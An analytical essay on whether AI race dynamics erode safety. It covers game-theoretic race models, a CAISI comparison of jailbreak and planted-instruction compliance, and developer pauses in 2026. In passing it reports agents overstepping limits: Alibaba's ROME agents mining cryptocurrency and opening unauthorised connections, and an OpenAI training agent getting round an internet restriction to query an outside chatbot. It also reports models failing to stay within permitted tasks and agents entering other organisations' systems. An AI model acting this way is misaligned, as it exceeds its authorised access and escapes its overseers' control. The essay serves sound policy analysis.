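The best-known government comparison of safety by country is now more than a year old. In September 2025, CAISI published tests comparing several DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

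Chance or small faults in the set-up are unlikely to explain differences that large, and a business choosing a model for an agent in 2025 had good reason to take them seriously. They are weaker evidence about the two countries. DeepSeek is one developer, and its R1-0528 came out in May 2025, while the American models included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. American developers had probably trained their models to resist a jailbreak that was already well known, so their 8 percent might have been higher with a new one. Refusals also protect the public less when a model has open weights, because anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing.

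How often a model complies with malicious requests also doesn't show how dangerous it is, because a weak model that answers every one may help an attacker less than a strong model that answers one in twelve. The 2026 government results on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't update the comparison, since they cover what those models can do, not whether they refuse such requests or resist manipulation. Companies' own tests are little help because, according to AI News, developers rarely report safety results on a common set of benchmarks.

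Almost all the agent incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 were American, but at least one earlier Chinese case is public. In December 2025, researchers working on Alibaba's ROME model noted that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open connections to outside computers without authorisation. Atherton and McGregor warn that prominent companies and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented in their database, and that a lack of records for a country doesn't mean a lack of incidents. As Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* points out, India's advisory doesn't name the developers whose agents entered Indian systems, so those cases can't be added to the American or Chinese total.

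## Does believing it is behind make a developer less careful?

A developer that believes it is close behind a rival has a reason to cut its safety work, but it doesn't always do so. Google moved to speed up its reviews after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI was earning far less than Anthropic, yet it paused training and later shelved a release after its agents got into other organisations' systems. In mathematical models of technology races, the effect of being behind depends on how far behind a developer is, how hostile its rivals are and how much it knows about them.

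### A model of the race

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and used five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- μ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more in the race than taking risks.
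- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team's score is c − s, so adding safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

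Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader is secure when the two are equal:

> s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e (its lead divided by the enmity) or 1, whichever is smaller. With enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 gives 0.25. In this example, halving the lead raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. The leader takes fewer precautions because the follower is close, even though the leader is still ahead.

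### What the teams know

The results change when the teams know less. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with enmity of 0.8.

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if μ = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ / 2e | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | c / (1 + e) | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leader | 59% | 35% |

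Complete ignorance is always the safest condition. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers are much less ignorant now, because they can compare their models with a rival's new model within days of its release.

A team that knows only its own capability takes less care the weaker it is, choosing a safety level of 0.5 at a capability of 0.9 but only 0.25 at 0.45. When all capabilities are public, a team that is far behind has little to gain from recklessness, and the danger comes from close races.

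Whether private or public information about teams' strength is more dangerous depends on how much skill matters. If each team knows only its own strength, a careless winner is likely only when both teams are weak, whereas if everyone's strength is public, a careless winner is likely whenever the two are close. As skill matters more, two weak teams become rare faster than two close ones do, so public information becomes riskier. More competitors increase that risk further, and with five teams instead of two, the 59 percent in the table becomes 79 percent.

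### When the leader is wrong about its lead

The paper assumes that any information teams have about their rivals is correct, so the following example, in which the leader is misinformed, goes beyond it. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the true lead is 0.4, but the leader believes, because of alarming reports, that its lead is only 0.2. It chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. The leader gains nothing by cutting safety, because it would have won anyway.

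Suppose the true lead is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a follower that knows the true lead can win with a level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70 percent, slightly less than the 75 percent if the leader had known its true lead, but the leader loses the race. A company that cares mainly about winning will therefore prefer to underestimate its lead rather than overestimate it.

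In the race for the atomic bomb, American fears about Germany's progress were too pessimistic. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that the American government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues found such an ignition very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. Fear of Germany doesn't fully explain the haste, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

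### How luck changes the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is:

> P(team 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number m is called decisiveness. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and almost always if m is 30. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

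Luck makes a race safer under most conditions, because a team won't give up much safety for a slightly better chance of winning. It also changes which kind of information is dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, with high enmity, public knowledge of every team's capability is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, mainly because a weak team can see that it is far behind and stop competing.

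Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War races as examples. During the missile gap, the Americans might have built more slowly if they had had credible Soviet figures. After Sputnik, the two countries really were close and both knew it, and the United States made its own satellite programme a priority. After a failed launch in December 1957, it put a satellite into orbit the following month. These examples fit the theory but don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it. They also support the claim that worried governments build faster more than the claim that they take fewer precautions.

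The first model counts only the winner's precautions, but developers that finish second also release their systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk too, both sides took less care, because each got only part of the benefit of its own caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a follower holds back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable. In related work that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, a wide gap is safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high. The models therefore disagree about a follower that is far behind and very hostile.

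Information about real AI developers' capabilities is partly public and partly private. Anyone can test a released model, but only the developer knows what it hasn't released. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise. A leading developer could therefore misjudge the size of its lead.

### Google and Bard

Google is the clearest case of haste. It had shown its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because a chatbot that invented facts could damage its reputation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the following month the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and had created a fast-track review, the "green lane", to check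 whether new AI products were fair and ethical.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its own. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that the head of Google's responsible innovation team had overruled a review that found Bard wasn't ready. She replied that a wider group had approved a limited, experimental launch with added safeguards.

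This is good evidence that the fear of falling behind changed Google's procedures, because the fast track came within weeks of the alarm. Other explanations account for part of the change. ChatGPT had shown that millions of people would accept a chatbot that made mistakes, so a reasonable company might have lowered its standard even without a rival. Google's earlier caution may also have protected its search advertising as much as the public. Google still took some care with Bard, opening it to users in two countries, with a waiting list, six weeks after announcing it.

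Microsoft, which had been far behind Google in search for years, also hurried. Within ten days of presenting its chatbot, it had to limit the length of conversations because the bot had threatened and insulted users. A developer in the lead can also hurry. In 2025, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late, when the model ranked first on the ECI.

### Testing time at OpenAI

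OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is weaker evidence, because customers were already testing GPT-5.2 when Altman declared the code red. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees wanted to delay the release so they could improve the model, which isn't the same as wanting more safety tests.

An earlier change is better documented. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers only days for safety evaluations that had taken months for earlier models. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations may be correct. An automated test can cover more in a day than a person can in a week, but it may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

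When that report appeared, OpenAI was second on the ECI, about two points behind Google, but it had led for most of the two years in which its testing times shrank. That pattern fits close competition better than a belief that it was behind. It also fits the public-information version of the race model, which predicts that a developer with a small lead will cut its precautions too.

### The pauses of 2026

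In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the industry's closest competitors slowed parts of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

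OpenAI went further in September. An agent in training had got round an internet restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that run and paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Days later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stuck to its permitted tasks in internal tests, according to a *Journal* report that Reuters relayed.

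Being behind does not always make a developer less careful. OpenAI shelved the release even though its second-quarter revenue had been only 58 percent of Anthropic's and Google was about to catch up with its best model on the Intelligence Index. The resulting lack of a new model in October could explain part of the standstill in revenue that the *Journal* later reported, though nobody has shown that it does.

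But the pauses came after public embarrassments, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI would do without one. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, and a company might hold it back for commercial reasons alone. The first pause was also a small delay relative to the pace of the race. The frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, so two weeks of progress is about half a point, too little for the index to detect. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run.

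Anthropic's lead may also explain its restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress. In the race model, the team with the biggest lead can be the most careful and still win, so the model can explain Anthropic's behaviour without assuming unusual virtue. Amodei has since claimed that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

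The pauses also cast doubt on the race model's assumption that each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed, because carelessness can slow a developer down too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If some precautions prevent such delays, a developer that is behind should want them as much as the leader does. This applies only to accidents that the developer itself would suffer from and notice in time, not to harms that fall on others years later.

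### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks make their commitments depend partly on what other developers do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protections in its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

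There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If a dangerous ability is already freely available from one company, another company's safeguards protect the public much less than they did before. But "less" need not mean "not at all". Suppose that each unprotected system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. A second one raises the total to 19 percent:

> 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

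A strict reading of OpenAI's third condition would rule out an adjustment in that case. But OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions have been met. A company under commercial pressure is likely to conclude that a rival's safeguards are worse than its own, and it may know little about them if the rival publishes nothing.

Anthropic's current policy, under which it might not pause if it lacks a significant lead, depends even more directly on beliefs about the race. Like the formula Δ/e, it calls for more caution when the lead is larger. A mistaken claim that Anthropic is losing its lead could therefore weaken its reason to pause. A correct claim could do the same, but then the policy would be working as intended.

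These clauses would be safer if they required an outside measurement. Anthropic could name in advance the index it will use and the margin that counts as a significant lead, and OpenAI could ask independent testers to compare a rival's safeguards with its own. Companies could still react to their competitors, but managers would find it harder to do so on the basis of a headline alone.

### How much time a lead can buy

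In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must now improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons: AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a large group of agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

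The second step has a limit. According to Kumari's summary in *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows. If they slow down more, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he regards as a serious threat to national security.

A little algebra shows what this means. Suppose that American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction r of their old speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China catches up after t months:

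> L + rt = t, which gives t = L / (1 − r)

If the Americans slow to a fraction r of their old speed, after t months they are (1 − r)t months behind their old schedule. China catches up when this equals the original American lead, L. If the lead is seven months and the Americans work at half speed, China catches up after 14 months. By then the Americans have made seven months' progress and gained seven months for safety work. Slowing down more sharply uses up the same seven months sooner.

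Amodei writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. On these assumptions, a lead of six to eight months is too short to provide that. He hopes that tighter limits on chips and better security at AI companies will widen the lead over the next three to five years. But the danger he describes could come within a year, in which case most of the extra lead would arrive too late.

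Mark Zuckerberg has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, warning that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead (quoted in Douglas, 2026, *AI: Between Two Monsters*). A delay that short could matter that much only if the lead were much smaller than most measurements suggest, or if the race were extremely decisive.

### Whether Chinese developers would slow down too

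The algebra depends on the assumption that Chinese developers would keep their speed, which ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown disputes. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American advances, by distillation or in other ways. Chinese developers can use American work to get closer, but they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to rely on their own resources for the last advances needed to overtake.

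On the most favourable reading, the lead that matters is then 13 to 14 months, and a slowdown could give the Americans about twice as much time. This is an upper limit because Chinese developers would keep what they have already learned. If they could continue from their present level at full speed, the Americans would gain only the original six or seven months. The true figure is probably between the two, and closer to the upper end if chips are China's main constraint.

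The answer also depends on how the slowdown works. ChinaTalk considers a rule that makes American companies hold finished models for six more months of safety tests. Chinese developers would then have to wait six months longer to learn from those models, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. But the best American model on sale would be older, so Chinese models would seem to customers to have caught up. The rule could therefore lead to headlines about American decline even if it had left the American lead intact.

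A limit on the computing power that companies use for research would shorten the American lead more. Each doubling of computing power adds about 3.25 months to a lead, according to the estimates behind ChinaTalk's figures. If American companies gave up half of their research computing power, a 6.5-month lead would shrink by about half, provided that copying still helped China as much as before. Giving up three-quarters would eliminate the lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that such limits would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it.

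Parrack thinks that even this exaggerates the danger to the United States, because a few months' lead in models matters less than a large lead in chips. He puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. If the United States had nine units and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run its models, 17 times as much as China's half unit. It could put far more AI systems to work, even if they were no better than China's.

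This argument is strong if AI's value comes mostly from using many good models, but much weaker if AI soon improves itself quickly, because a slightly better model might then increase its lead over a larger number of ordinary ones. In the race models' terms, Parrack's argument depends on decisiveness being fairly low, while Amodei's fear of self-improvement implies that it could become very high. Parrack's case would also be weaker if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, and he considers both possibilities.

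China's reaction also matters. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It describes another race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to overtake it. The way out in that model is to make the follower more afraid of a catastrophe rather than to give it fewer chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

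Under the formula Δ/e, if chip controls widened the American lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5, because the added enmity would cancel the gain from the larger lead. These numbers are invented, but anyone who defends the controls as a safety measure has to expect the larger lead to raise safety more than the added enmity lowers it.

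Both sides could do better with an agreement. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.1 to the follower. If both promised complete safety and kept their word, it would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. But a follower that secretly lowered its safety to just under 0.6 could win and get almost 0.6, nearly three times what it would get by keeping its word. Each side would therefore need a way to check on the other. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the difference inside American companies, but China hasn't agreed to anything similar.
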